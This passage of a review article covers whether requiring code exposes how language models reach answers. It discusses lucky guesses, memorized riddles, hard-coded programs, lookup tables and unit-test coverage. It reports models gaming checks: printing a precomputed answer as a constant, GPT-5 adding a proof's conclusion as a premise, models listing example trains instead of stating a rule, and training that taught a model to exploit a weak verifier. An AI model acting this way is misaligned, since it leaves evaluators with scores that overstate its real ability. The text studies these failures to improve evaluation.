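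When Gull and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini a Python interpreter, neither model's accuracy changed by more than 5 points. Running code should help if calculation is the main weakness, but Claude had little room to improve, and both models could choose when to use the interpreter, so requiring code might have had a larger effect. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning setting to medium increased its accuracy by about 12 points, but the experts had read responses written at the default setting.

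Gull and colleagues also looked for calculation errors in correct answers. A script recomputed the calculations each model displayed and flagged any result that wasn't correctly rounded. It flagged at least one result in 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's correct answers and in 23.2% of Qwen3-235B's. An expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags. Qwen displayed about three times as many calculations per response, which explains only part of the difference.

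Many of these slips may be trivial. Writing 3.142 × 2 = 6.285 instead of 6.284 would trigger a flag, but the final answer could easily stay within the permitted 0.2%. The script also can't detect a wrong formula if the arithmetic is correct. On a separate set of responses, the script and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers. The flags are therefore a poor guide to how many correct answers have a serious fault in their reasoning.

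### Answers that are easy to guess or remember

Lucky answers should be most common when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model can properly solve a share k of the questions and picks at random among m options on the rest. The share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses is then

(1 − k) / (1 − k + mk)

If a model can solve 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, lucky guesses make up 25% of its correct answers on yes-or-no questions and 12% on questions with five options. On AIME problems, which have a thousand possible answers, they make up less than 0.1%. Real guesses aren't random, and a model that can rule out some options will guess correctly more often.

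*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* gives the example of asking whether a network of points can be colored with two colors so that no two connected points match. A model can take a shortcut and answer "no" at once if it finds a loop with an odd number of points and applies the theorem that such a loop makes this impossible. This use of the theorem is sound, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have worked out the answer without it.

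In ProofGrid, the paper's own benchmark, models write, check and repair proofs in a simple logical notation. A proof is much harder to guess than a verdict because every step has to follow from earlier ones, and a computer can check each step. The checker tolerates small deviations in notation and looks for the first substantive error, which reduces the risk that a model fails only because it can't write the notation.

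Models with similar final-answer scores can differ greatly at writing proofs. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems with short answers, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, Gemini 94% and DeepSeek 49%. The two benchmarks use different problems, so these scores don't show that most of GPT-4.1's answers on MATH 500 came from bad reasoning.

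Comparing models' verdicts and proofs on the same inferences gives better evidence of a mismatch. Models often wrote proofs with an invalid step but rejected that step when asked about it on its own. Scoring only their verdicts on single steps would therefore overestimate their ability to build a proof.

Familiar questions can cause the same problem even when the answer is open-ended. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses a riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of the horse. The altered version changes the second Friday to Monday, so that counting the days gives the answer. Across 30 such pairs, nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals.

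Memorization explains at least some of the models' success. Some models could complete many of the original riddles almost word for word when given the first 40% of the text. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Changing a few words was enough to expose this reliance on memory, while requiring code would hardly help, since riddles don't translate naturally into programs. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

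### Why the rates differ

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest rates of defective reasoning behind correct answers, although the answers to its competition mathematics problems are hard to guess. A panel of four language models read 1,920 reasoning traces that Nemotron 3 Super wrote for the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME. The panel reported a defect in 505 of the 1,536 traces with a correct answer and in 372 of the 384 with a wrong one. Wang and colleagues caution that these reports are the panel's judgments and not ground truth.

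| Correct answers examined | Fault counted | Share with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, three models (Yeadon and colleagues) | No valid argument for the answer | 1% |
| Physics, three models (Yeadon and colleagues) | Any false step | 16% |
| ConceptARC as text, o3 (Beger and colleagues) | Rule fails on the examples | 6% |
| ConceptARC as text, o3 (Beger and colleagues) | Rule fails or is unintended | 27% |
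| Engineering, 11 models (Gull and colleagues) | Wrong displayed calculation | 0.6% to 23%, depending on the model |
| AIME 2026, Nemotron 3 Super (Wang and colleagues) | Any defect reported by a panel of models | 33% |

In both the physics and the ConceptARC results, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning is low or high depending on what counts as a fault. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking proofs, similarly separates fatal errors, which invalidate the whole proof, from recoverable ones, which are local defects that may leave the proof intact. By that standard, most of the 24 physics errors would probably be recoverable.

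The AIME panel used a much broader definition of error, which included unproven assumptions and incomplete checks of cases. The physics annotators were told to ignore these unless the claim was false. The panel also read full reasoning traces, which averaged about 13,000 tokens and 150 steps, whereas the physics solutions with errors typically had 10 to 13 steps. A longer trace has more room for false starts that the model later corrects. The panel applied its most serious label, "fatal", an average of 0.17 times per trace with a correct answer and 2.31 times per trace with a wrong one.

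Results also depend on who judges the reasoning. A language model may report an error that isn't there, and people who know the answer may overlook a real one. Judging is also easier when readers know the answer is wrong and only have to classify the mistake. That may be one reason the engineering experts agreed so closely, while the physicists and the models disagreed in a fifth of cases about whether a solution contained an error.

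The number of plausible answers explains some of the remaining differences. Both lucky physics solutions had answers with few alternatives. One was a choice between up and down, and the other was a small whole number. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the only plausible outputs were a blue line along the top or one down the right side, so a model with the wrong rule would still be right about half the time.

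Difficulty affects both kinds of mismatch. A model can usually apply the right method to easy problems, so a larger share of its wrong answers there are slips. It is more likely to reach a correct answer through incomplete or flawed reasoning when the problem is hard. Gull and colleagues cite earlier work on competition mathematics in which up to half of the correct answers relied on flawed steps. The physics questions were also hard, yet almost all the correct answers had valid arguments, so difficulty alone doesn't make final answers unreliable.

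### When to use another format

These results give little reason to require code for hard, multi-step problems whose answers are difficult to guess. If about 1% of correct answers lack a valid argument, checking the answer key is a better use of an evaluator's time. Someone who wants to use the written solutions, for instance to teach students, has more reason to worry about the 16% that contain a false step. But requiring a program wouldn't necessarily make the written solutions more accurate.

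Yes-or-no questions justify a different answer format, but it needn't be code. In the coloring problem, the evaluator could ask for a valid coloring or, if there is none, for an odd loop. A short script can check either one, and a model is unlikely to guess either for a large network. For logical arguments, the evaluator could ask for a formal proof, which a program can also check and a model is also unlikely to guess.

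For problems with a lot of calculation, the right format depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the aim is to test whether a model knows the engineering method, scoring that takes away every mark for one slip is seriously flawed, especially for weaker models. Requiring code would let the computer do the arithmetic. Giving credit for correct intermediate values would also help, without requiring the model to program. Neither change would much affect the ranking of the strongest models, which already score close to 100%.

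The case for requiring a program is strongest for puzzles with a hidden rule. o3 produced more than a quarter of its correct grids without stating the intended rule, and two models that stated that rule equally often scored 21 points apart when only their grids were counted. A program would state the rule precisely enough to run on new grids, but those grids would expose a wrong rule only if they differed from the examples in the right ways. In a puzzle about a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A program based on that rule would have given the correct output for every test grid in the puzzle.

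## Whether the program contains the reasoning that produced the answer

Some supporters of code go further and claim that a program guarantees a faithful explanation of the answer. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a method that Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model translates a question into steps written partly in English and partly in code. A Python interpreter or another solver then runs the code to produce the answer. Lyu and colleagues claimed that the steps are therefore guaranteed to explain the answer faithfully.

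That guarantee covers only the second stage. As with the bakery program, the code shows how the computer got the answer but not how the model came to write the code. Lyu and colleagues acknowledged that the translation stage remains opaque.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which presents a similar method for logic problems, describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". If a premise is mistranslated, the solver will correctly solve the wrong problem. But even a correct program may not show where its answer came from.

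### Three programs for one meeting

Suppose Ana and Ben need a one-hour meeting that starts on the hour, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. On the 24-hour clock, Ana is busy at 9, 10 and 13, and Ben is busy at 10, 11 and 15. That leaves 12, 14 and 16, and the evaluator accepts any of them.

A model might compare the two calendars in its trace, settle on 12 and write that into the program as a constant:

```python
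print(12)
```

It might instead write a program that checks both calendars but tries 12 before any other hour:

```python
busy = {9, 10, 13} | {10, 11, 15}
order = [12, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15, 16]
print(next(h for h in order if h not in busy))
```

Or it might ignore what it found in the trace and have the program go through the day in order:

```python
busy = {9, 10, 13} | {10, 11, 15}
print(next(h for h in range(9, 17) if h not in busy))
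```

All three programs print 12, so code-output scoring gives each full marks. But the one-line program leaves out the calendars, and a reader couldn't use it to check the answer.

The program that tries 12 first takes that starting time from the trace, but it still checks the time against the calendars. If the model had overlooked Ben's 11 o'clock appointment while thinking and settled on 11, the one-line program would print 11 and fail. The program with the reordered list would try 11 first, find it taken and go on to 12, provided the model had copied Ben's calendar into the code correctly.

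Testing the programs on other calendars would also expose the constant, though not necessarily a lookup table. But scheduling benchmarks usually ask for a program that solves a single instance, so there are no other calendars to test it on.

### Programs that only check a guess

Researchers noticed programs of this kind before most models wrote long reasoning traces. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) gave six models 14 tasks that a program can solve, and studied when the models used code and when they reasoned in text. One task was Game 24, in which the player combines a few given numbers using arithmetic to make 24.

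To make 24 from the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tried different orders and operations. The newer GPT-4o-mini guessed an expression and used Python only to evaluate it, so its program did none of the searching. One of its guesses was (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which equals 25. A full search would have found that multiplying by the 1 instead of adding it gives 24, but the model just guessed again.

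Telling a model to use code often led to a program that only calculated an expression the model had already chosen in text. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer with code, it tried a few combinations of 1, 3, 4 and 6 in text and settled on (6 − 1) × (4 − 3). It then wrote a program that calculated this expression and printed the result, 5.

Requiring code therefore didn't reliably improve scores. Two of the models took the same five tasks under both instructions, with these success rates:

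| Task | GPT-4o, text only (%) | GPT-4o, code only (%) | o1-preview, text only (%) | o1-preview, code only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 24 | 23 | 5 | 69 | 82 |
| Planning a robot's path | 44 | 71 | 61 | 59 |
| Assigning robots to lift boxes | 57 | 30 | 56 | 86 |
| Moving boxes with robot arms | 30 | 37 | 60 | 64 |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 52 | 40 | 72 | 78 |

Code helped o1-preview on four of the five tasks but GPT-4o on only two. With a plain request for code, GPT-4o scored 5% on Game 24. Its score rose to 88% when Chen and colleagues instead added the standard instructions of AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents. These include writing code where it would help and checking the result. The 5% score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o couldn't write a search. An evaluator who had used only the plain request would have greatly underestimated its ability at the game.

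These models are now about two years old or more, and o1-preview was the only reasoning model among them, but the difference between the two uses of code has persisted. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) distinguishes the calculator pattern, in which code only computes or verifies, from the algorithmic pattern, in which the model expresses the whole problem as a program. Code-output scoring treats both as programs, although only the algorithmic pattern shows an evaluator the method that supporters of code want to see.

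### Solving the problem before writing the program

Reasoning models have much more room to work out an answer before they write code. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured how often these models do so. The study follows up Amonkar and colleagues' earlier comparison of formalizers, in which they came across DeepSeek-R1's hard-coded itinerary.

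They took 100 problems from each of four datasets. Calendar Scheduling problems are like the one about Ana and Ben, and Meeting Planning problems involve planning a route across a city to meet as many friends as possible. ZebraLogic has logic puzzles about who owns what, and BlocksWorld problems involve restacking blocks.

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B each wrote two programs for every problem, one in ordinary Python and one in a language that leaves the search to a solver. The solver language was Z3, except on BlocksWorld, where it was the planning language PDDL. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used one language per dataset, for a total of 2,000 responses across the three models. The Python and Z3 prompts included the instruction to write a program that solves the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose".

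Amonkar and colleagues then searched the traces for passages that assign, test or rule out values of the unknowns, which they call solver-like behavior. For example, "Ben is busy at 11, so try 12" would count, but restating Ben's calendar or deciding how to store it would not. Another model, Gemma 4, labeled every paragraph, and a human annotator who couldn't see its labels agreed with it on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

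Despite the instruction, 85% of the traces contained such passages, which took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, these passages alone stated a complete answer. They were also longer for larger problems, averaging 3,873 tokens per trace on the smallest third of Meeting Planning problems and 10,971 on the largest third. This defeats much of the purpose of a formalizer, which is to leave the search to a computer as problems grow.

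Most of the programs nevertheless repeated the search. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, Gemma classified 1,628 (91%) as computing the answer without taking any part of it from the trace. Of the other 163 (9%), some printed the trace's answer as a constant, others computed an answer but hard-coded some of the trace's decisions, and a few searched in a way that favored the trace's answer, like the program that tries 12 first.

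| What the program did | Programs | Correct when the trace's answer was right | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed the trace's answer | 47 | 26 of 26 | 0 of 19 |
| Fixed some decisions from the trace | 88 | At least 93% | 1 of 13 |
| Favored the trace's answer in its search | 28 | At least 93% | 2 of 2 |
| Searched independently | 1,628 | At least 93% | 32% of 84 |

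The last two columns cover only responses in which the trace stated a complete answer that a script could check.

GPT-OSS wrote one of the hard-coded programs for a problem about planning a meeting with Robert. In its trace, it calculated that leaving Nob Hill at 10:58 and traveling for 17 minutes would mean arriving at the Presidio at 11:15, in time for a two-hour meeting. Its program just printed the finished itinerary, which was already written into the code as four sentences. The itinerary was valid, so the program passed. On another problem, the model chose the route and the length of the meeting in its trace, and its program only added up the times.

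Scoring a program's output can't distinguish a hard-coded program from a real search when the trace is right. All 26 hard-coded programs with a correct answer passed. Hard-coded programs were too few to affect the scores much across the whole study, but 40 of the 47 came from GPT-OSS writing Python for Meeting Planning. It got 66 of those 100 problems right, and up to 28 of its correct results could have come from a printed constant. The 66% score could therefore greatly overstate the share of meeting problems that GPT-OSS can write a program to solve.

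### What the recomputed answers are worth

The study supports the case for code more strongly than its 85% figure suggests. Nine out of ten programs contained a complete method for getting from the problem to the printed answer. A reader can inspect that method, and a computer can rerun it. But in most traces the model had already reached an answer before writing the program, so the program often isn't a record of how the model first found it.

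Recomputing also corrected some mistakes. When the trace's answer was wrong, about a third of the independent programs still printed a correct one, while no hard-coded program did. But 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace, most likely because the model misread a condition and repeated the misreading in its code. If it thinks Ben is free at 11, for example, even a correct search will return 11. Amonkar and colleagues also acknowledge that Gemma may have missed some subtler copying.

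One of the paper's examples shows that an answer found in the trace can subtly influence the program. GPT-OSS had to schedule a half-hour meeting for Emily, Melissa and Frank, and Frank didn't want to meet after 9:30. In the trace, GPT-OSS considered whether this meant the meeting had to start or finish by 9:30. It worked out that 9:00 to 9:30 was the only slot that suited everyone, then cited that result when it decided to require a finish by 9:30 "to be safe". Gemma labeled the program independent because it searched all the calendars. The choice didn't affect the answer, because Melissa was busy from 9:30 to 10:00, which ruled out a later start. In another problem, however, a model could settle an ambiguous condition by choosing the reading that fits an answer it already has.

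The labels for programs are also less certain than those for paragraphs. Amonkar and colleagues checked the labels for 60 programs against comparison labels and found agreement on 57. But another language model produced 20 of the comparison labels, and the human annotator who produced the other 40 had seen Gemma's evidence before judging. A trace also doesn't record everything that happens inside a model, as Claude's addition of 36 and 59 showed. A model could reach an answer without writing it down, and this method wouldn't detect it.

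It is unclear whether the extra work in the trace helps the model. Amonkar and colleagues compared responses to the same problem and found no link between the amount of solver-like text and accuracy. Traces with none of it led to a correct program 9 percentage points less often than traces with some, but mainly because more of the programs crashed (25% compared with 12%). Working through an instance in the trace may help a model write code that runs.

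The language of the program mattered more than which model wrote it. The models did a larger share of the solving in their traces when they had to write Python than when they could use Z3 or PDDL. On Meeting Planning, that share was 20 percentage points higher with Python than with Z3. With Python, the model has to design a search through the possible orders of visits, which Z3 makes unnecessary. On Calendar Scheduling and ZebraLogic, where the search is easier to program, the differences were 6 and 3 points. The difference on BlocksWorld was 16 points, but the PDDL prompt included a reference file that the Python prompt lacked, which may explain some of it.

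### Models with hidden traces

Amonkar and colleagues excluded the leading closed models, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, because their developers provide at most a summary of the trace. The figures may therefore not hold for these models, whose scores attract the most attention. Even among the three models tested, the figures varied considerably, with nearly all the hard-coded answers coming from GPT-OSS.

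An evaluator can still look for a printed constant in any model's program. But without the reasoning trace, it is hard to tell whether other details came from the problem or from an answer the model already had. In a program that schedules a meeting, for example, a list of hours that starts with 12 might be a sign of copying, or it might reflect a preference for meeting at noon.

An evaluation can instead make the model commit to its translation of the problem before solving it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) used this approach with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. The models had to translate English premises and a conclusion into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and then prove the conclusion or its negation.

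Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises match the English problem statement. A model could therefore list the conclusion as a premise and prove it in one step, just as a program could output the answer with `print(12)` without computing it.

Kim and colleagues found no evidence that the models systematically cheated in this way when writing the translation and the proof together. The models usually reported that they couldn't find a proof, even when the prompt required a particular answer and included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

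The result changed when Kim and colleagues settled the translation first and asked for the proof in a separate step. GPT-5 then added its own premises in 107 of 909 runs, although it was supposed to leave the translation unchanged. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, it added the conclusion itself as a premise. GPT-5 tended to add premises after an earlier proof attempt had failed, so this looks more like a last resort than a habit. A script could find the additions by comparing the two stages, without GPT-5's trace.

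DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation afterwards, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise to begin with. In one problem, its trace contained the remark that a certain reading of a premise "would make the theorem trivial", and it then used that reading. The two stages were consistent, so comparing them didn't reveal the mistranslation. GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as a premise. It still answered "Uncertain", apparently because it didn't treat its own proof as legitimate.

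Fixing the translation therefore catches a model that changes the problem late, but not one that gets it wrong from the start. To catch the early error, someone has to compare the program with the original wording. The trace can help, as it did with DeepSeek-R1, but the closed models' traces are hidden.

### Hiding the values until the program runs

Amonkar and colleagues also tested three ways of keeping models from solving the problem in the trace. The simplest was a warning in the prompt, with an example of what to avoid. Each of the two versions they tested reduced the solver-like share of the trace from 20% to between 14% and 15%. Most traces still contained some solver-like text, and accuracy didn't change.

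The warnings worked better against printed constants. The number of hard-coded programs GPT-OSS wrote for Meeting Planning fell from 40 to zero with one warning and to one with the other. But with one of the warnings, the number of programs that fixed part of the answer rose from 11 to 15. These programs included the problem's conditions but followed an order of visits that the model had chosen in its trace. A warning may therefore replace an obvious shortcut with one that is harder to spot.

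Another approach was to put five problems in one prompt and ask for five separate programs, in the hope that the extra work would make the model less likely to solve each one by hand. Solver-like text per problem fell by 62%, but the rest of the reasoning shrank almost as much. Accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points overall, and by 15 to 26 points on the logic puzzles.

The most effective remedy was to withhold the values from the model. Amonkar and colleagues replaced every name, time, duration and place in a problem with a placeholder such as Person1 or T3, and numbered the times at random so that T1 wasn't necessarily earlier than T2. The model had to write its program with the placeholders, and the computer filled in the real values only when it ran the program.

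In the problem of Ana and Ben, the model would learn that the working day runs from T3 to T4, that Person1 is busy at T3, T1 and T2, and that Person2 is busy at T1, T6 and T5. It could then write:

```python
busy = {VALUES[t] for t in ["T3", "T1", "T2", "T6", "T5"]}
day = range(VALUES["T3"], VALUES["T4"])
print(next(h for h in day if h not in busy))
```

When the program runs, `VALUES` supplies 9 for T3, 17 for T4 and so on, and the program prints 12. The model can write `print(12)` only by chance, because it isn't given any of the times.

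Amonkar and colleagues tried this with Qwen and GPT-OSS on the two scheduling datasets. Solver-like text fell by 97%, from an average of 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. On the same problems, the two warnings had reduced it by only 32% and 18%. The 97% may be an underestimate, because Gemma tended to mislabel harmless passages about placeholders as solving.

Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points on average, which is within the margin of error, and GPT-OSS's score for Meeting Planning in Python rose from 66% to 82%. For 13 of the 28 problems that GPT-OSS newly solved there, its earlier program had taken something from the trace's answer. Preventing this shortcut seems to have helped the model, probably because its programs searched more reliably than the model did itself.

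Hiding the values changed how the models reasoned. GPT-OSS's traces became 31% shorter, but Qwen's became 54% longer and more than tripled on Calendar Scheduling. The longest Qwen traces that Amonkar and colleagues read considered values the hidden data might contain, such as an appointment that ends at midnight. Programmers have to consider such cases too, but scheduling a single meeting doesn't require it.

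The method therefore brings the test closer to requiring a general program. An evaluator could then run each program with several sets of values, as with unit tests. The number of people and appointments would stay the same, so the program would still be less general than one that accepts any calendar.

### Which problems allow it

Placeholders work only when an evaluator can separate a problem's values from its structure. Scheduling problems suit them well because the structure is who has appointments, the values are the appointment times, and there is almost nothing to solve without the times. Many school word problems would also qualify. The bakery's 200, 93, 39 and 6 could all become placeholders, and the model could still write the subtraction and the final addition.

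Placeholders are less suitable for logic puzzles, and Amonkar and colleagues didn't try them there. Suppose the clues say that Ann sits to the left of Bob and that Cy isn't in the first of three chairs. Replacing the names with Person1, Person2 and Person3 hides nothing useful, because the model can still work out who could sit where. In ARC puzzles, by contrast, hiding the colors in the example grids would remove the evidence for the rule.

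Competition mathematics falls in between. Replacing a number with a placeholder may leave the method unchanged or turn a question about one special case into a much harder general problem. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) instead trained a model to do its reasoning in the program for such problems.

Hwang and colleagues observe that models with access to Python often complete a derivation in prose and run code only to confirm the result. Sometimes a model makes a mistake in the prose and copies the wrong value into the code as a constant, so running the code doesn't reveal the error. They therefore trained a small model to write a short plan in prose and then only code, with each piece of code building on the output of the pieces before it.

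The resulting model, THINC-4B, took its final answer from Python's output 99.2% of the time. That figure doesn't rule out hard-coded answers by itself, because `print(12)` also produces output, but the format gives the model little opportunity to work out an answer in prose first. Reasoning in code didn't reduce accuracy in this case. THINC-4B averaged 78.1% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 73.8% for ASTER-4B, which has the same base model but alternates between prose and code.

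Learning to reason in this format took a lot of training, however. After Hwang and colleagues taught the model the format with 12,200 worked solutions, it averaged only 48.1%, while the original model scored about 63% when simply given access to Python. The score recovered only after further training that rewarded correct final answers. Evaluators usually have to test a model as it is, and a model that hasn't practiced reasoning in code might lose marks because of the format even if its mathematics is sound.

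## How much guessing and memorization passes unit tests

A program that prints a stored answer can pass when the evaluator runs it on only one instance, as some of GPT-OSS's meeting programs did. Supporters of requiring code expect such programs, lucky guesses, and rules that are almost right to fail a longer list of unit tests. Whether they fail depends on how the evaluator chose the tests and whether the model has seen the problem before.

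### The odds of a lucky pass

A blind guess is right 1 time in 4 on a question with four options, and 1 time in 1,000 on an AIME problem. Unit tests multiply such odds. If a wrong program has probability p of passing each test and the tests are independent, its probability of passing all k tests is

pᵏ

A program that guesses yes or no at random would pass all ten tests 1 time in 1,024. A rule that gives the right output for 90% of inputs would pass eight tests, roughly the HumanEval average per problem, 43% of the time. It would pass 68 tests, the UTMath average per problem, less than 0.1% of the time.

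Real tests aren't independent, because a wrong program usually fails on one kind of input and works on all the others. The triangle program with `<=` in place of `<` is wrong only when the perimeter is divisible by 4. Ten perimeters drawn at random would miss the mistake about 6% of the time. Testing 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 would miss it because none of them is divisible by 4. Any four consecutive perimeters would catch it, since one of them must be divisible by 4.

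Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, developed a way to count useful tests. For each programming problem, they made a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, and wrote 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If all the other columns can be reconstructed by adding and subtracting multiples of a few, any program in the table that passes those few tests must pass the rest. The smallest number of columns that allows this is the rank of the table, so that many tests are enough to catch every wrong program in it.

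The ranks were small. Luo and colleagues started with about 554,000 wrong programs from programming contests and reduced them to 9,347 that represent the distinct patterns of failure in 877 problems, or about 11 per problem. A dozen well-chosen tests can therefore replace a much longer list. Choosing them is hard, however, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance how programs will go wrong. The best automatic method that Luo and colleagues tried produced tests that caught only about 60% of the 9,347 programs.

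The formula also assumes that a program must pass every test. Under partial credit, a rule that works for 90% of inputs earns about 90% of the marks however many tests there are. The difference is large on the integer-sequence benchmark by O'Malley and colleagues, where o3 got an average of 29.7% of the tested terms right on recent hard sequences but got every term right for only 4.4% of those sequences. Some of the partly correct programs may have deserved partial credit because they had the right rule but ran out of time.

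### Regions of a circle

A wrong rule can pass several tests in a row. In a well-known problem, n points on a circle are joined in every pair by straight lines, and the task is to find the largest number of regions the lines can divide the circle into. The answers for one to five points are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A rule that doubles the number of regions with each added point matches all five, but it gives 32 for six points, where the correct answer is 31.

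The correct rule comes from adding the lines one at a time. The circle starts as one region. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses inside the circle. There are C(n, 2) lines, one for each pair of points. There are C(n, 4) crossings, because any four points form a four-sided figure whose two diagonals cross once. The total is

C(n, 4) + C(n, 2) + 1

which gives 15 + 15 + 1 = 31 for six points. Here are three programs a model might submit:

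```python
from math import comb

def doubling(n):
    return 2 ** (n - 1)

TERMS = [1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 57, 99]   # continue to the 44th term
def stored(n):
    return TERMS[n - 1]

def regions(n):
    return comb(n, 4) + comb(n, 2) + 1
```

The first program passes five tests and fails the sixth, so it would earn five sixths of the marks under partial credit and none under all-or-nothing marking. The second is a lookup table. The sequence's entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists 44 terms, and a table that contains them all passes every test drawn from that list but fails on the 45th term, 149,986, which the third program computes correctly. The entry also links to a file with the first 1,000 terms, so an evaluator could easily add tests on later terms.

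Many sequences in the encyclopedia start with a pattern that later breaks. In *Where Induction Runs Out*, Ganeshan (2026) searched 20,000 of them for recurrences, which are rules that compute each term from earlier ones. In 1,887 sequences, a recurrence fitted some of the early terms but none fitted the first 30. When Ganeshan repeated the search on those sequences with every term the encyclopedia holds, 1,698 of them (90%) had at least 40 terms and still no recurrence that fitted. The search covered only one family of rules, so some of these sequences may follow a simple rule of another kind. But a model that looks for a formula in a short list of terms will often find a wrong one.

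Such patterns don't always mislead models. Ganeshan showed three models the first 20 terms of sequences of this kind and let them reply that they had found no formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave that reply for 11 of 17 sequences, Llama 3.3 70B for 17 of 19 and GPT-4o for 19 of 20.

### Lookup tables in the integer-sequence benchmark

O'Malley and colleagues tried to keep lookup tables out of their benchmark. Half of its sequences are among the oldest in the encyclopedia, and the other half are recent additions. They gave the model each sequence's name and comments but not its terms, and warned it that a program with a lookup table would fail. GPT-4o then read each program and flagged the ones that contained a table.

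| Model | Flagged, recent easy (%) | Flagged, recent hard (%) | Flagged, oldest hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | 37.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 22.0 | 47.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 | 22.0 | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not reported |

Despite the warning, most models wrote tables, far more often for hard sequences. O'Malley and colleagues suggest that models use memorized values when they can't find an algorithm. The higher rates on the oldest hard sequences fit that explanation, since those values have been public for decades. But a model is unlikely to have memorized a sequence published after most of its training data. In tables for those sequences, it may have worked out some values in its reasoning trace and copied them into the program, as GPT-OSS did with its itineraries, or it may have made them up.

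Some lookup tables were also reasonable attempts. The hard sequences include Ramsey numbers, which are so difficult to compute that mathematicians know only a few of them. The prompt prohibited "hardcoding values that can be computed without hardcoding", and no practical Python program can compute the later Ramsey numbers in four seconds.

GPT-4o was a fairly good judge of whether a program contained a table. It agreed with one of the researchers on 86% of programs at first, and on 95% of a new set after the researchers gave it six labeled examples. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy for the easy sequences, where tables were rare. If only 3% of programs contain a table, a judge that never flags anything will be right 97% of the time. O'Malley and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss tables and flag legitimate programs, and that people can disagree about what counts as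 a table. A legitimate program may store the first few terms because the rule needs them as starting values.

The judge also checked only for tables, so the tests have to catch mistakes like the one in `doubling`, which computes its output from a short but incorrect rule.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

A model can write what looks like a rule but works only for the examples in the prompt. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with puzzles about trains. The prompt describes several trains and their cars, and states which go east and which go west. The model must write a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A computer then applies the rule to the same trains.

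Some models just listed the eastbound trains by name. Others wrote a list in the form of a rule, for example that a train goes east if it contains car0_1 or any of several other named cars. Both kinds of answer label every train in the prompt correctly, so they pass an ordinary check.

Helff and colleagues exposed the lists by renaming the trains and cars and running the same output again. A rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list of old names doesn't. These are the results on the 250 hardest puzzles, with the last column calculated by adding the lists to the real rules:

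| Model | Real rule (%) | List that passed the ordinary check | Score without renaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 1 of 250 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44 | 59 of 250 | 68 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3 | 184 of 250 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 of 250 | 1 |

The ordinary check would have ranked GPT-5 Nano well above GPT-5, although Nano found a real rule for only 3% of the puzzles. More reasoning didn't prevent the problem. When Helff and colleagues raised GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, the number of lists rose from 0 to 18 to 59, and the share of real rules rose from 8% to 23% to 44%.

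Training on weak checks can teach a model to exploit them. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on the puzzles, rewarding one for passing the ordinary check and the other for passing after the names had changed. About halfway through training, the first copy began to score much higher on the ordinary check than on the one with changed names. The second copy showed no such gap. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the puzzles cover only one kind of reasoning, so the rates may not hold for current models or other tasks.

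A program can also fit the examples by being more complicated than necessary. In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) scored text-rewriting programs on the same examples used to write them, and the programs that passed were on average more complex than the programs that generated those examples. A more complex program isn't necessarily wrong, but it would have to be tested on new examples to find out.

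### Memorized answers and memorized programs

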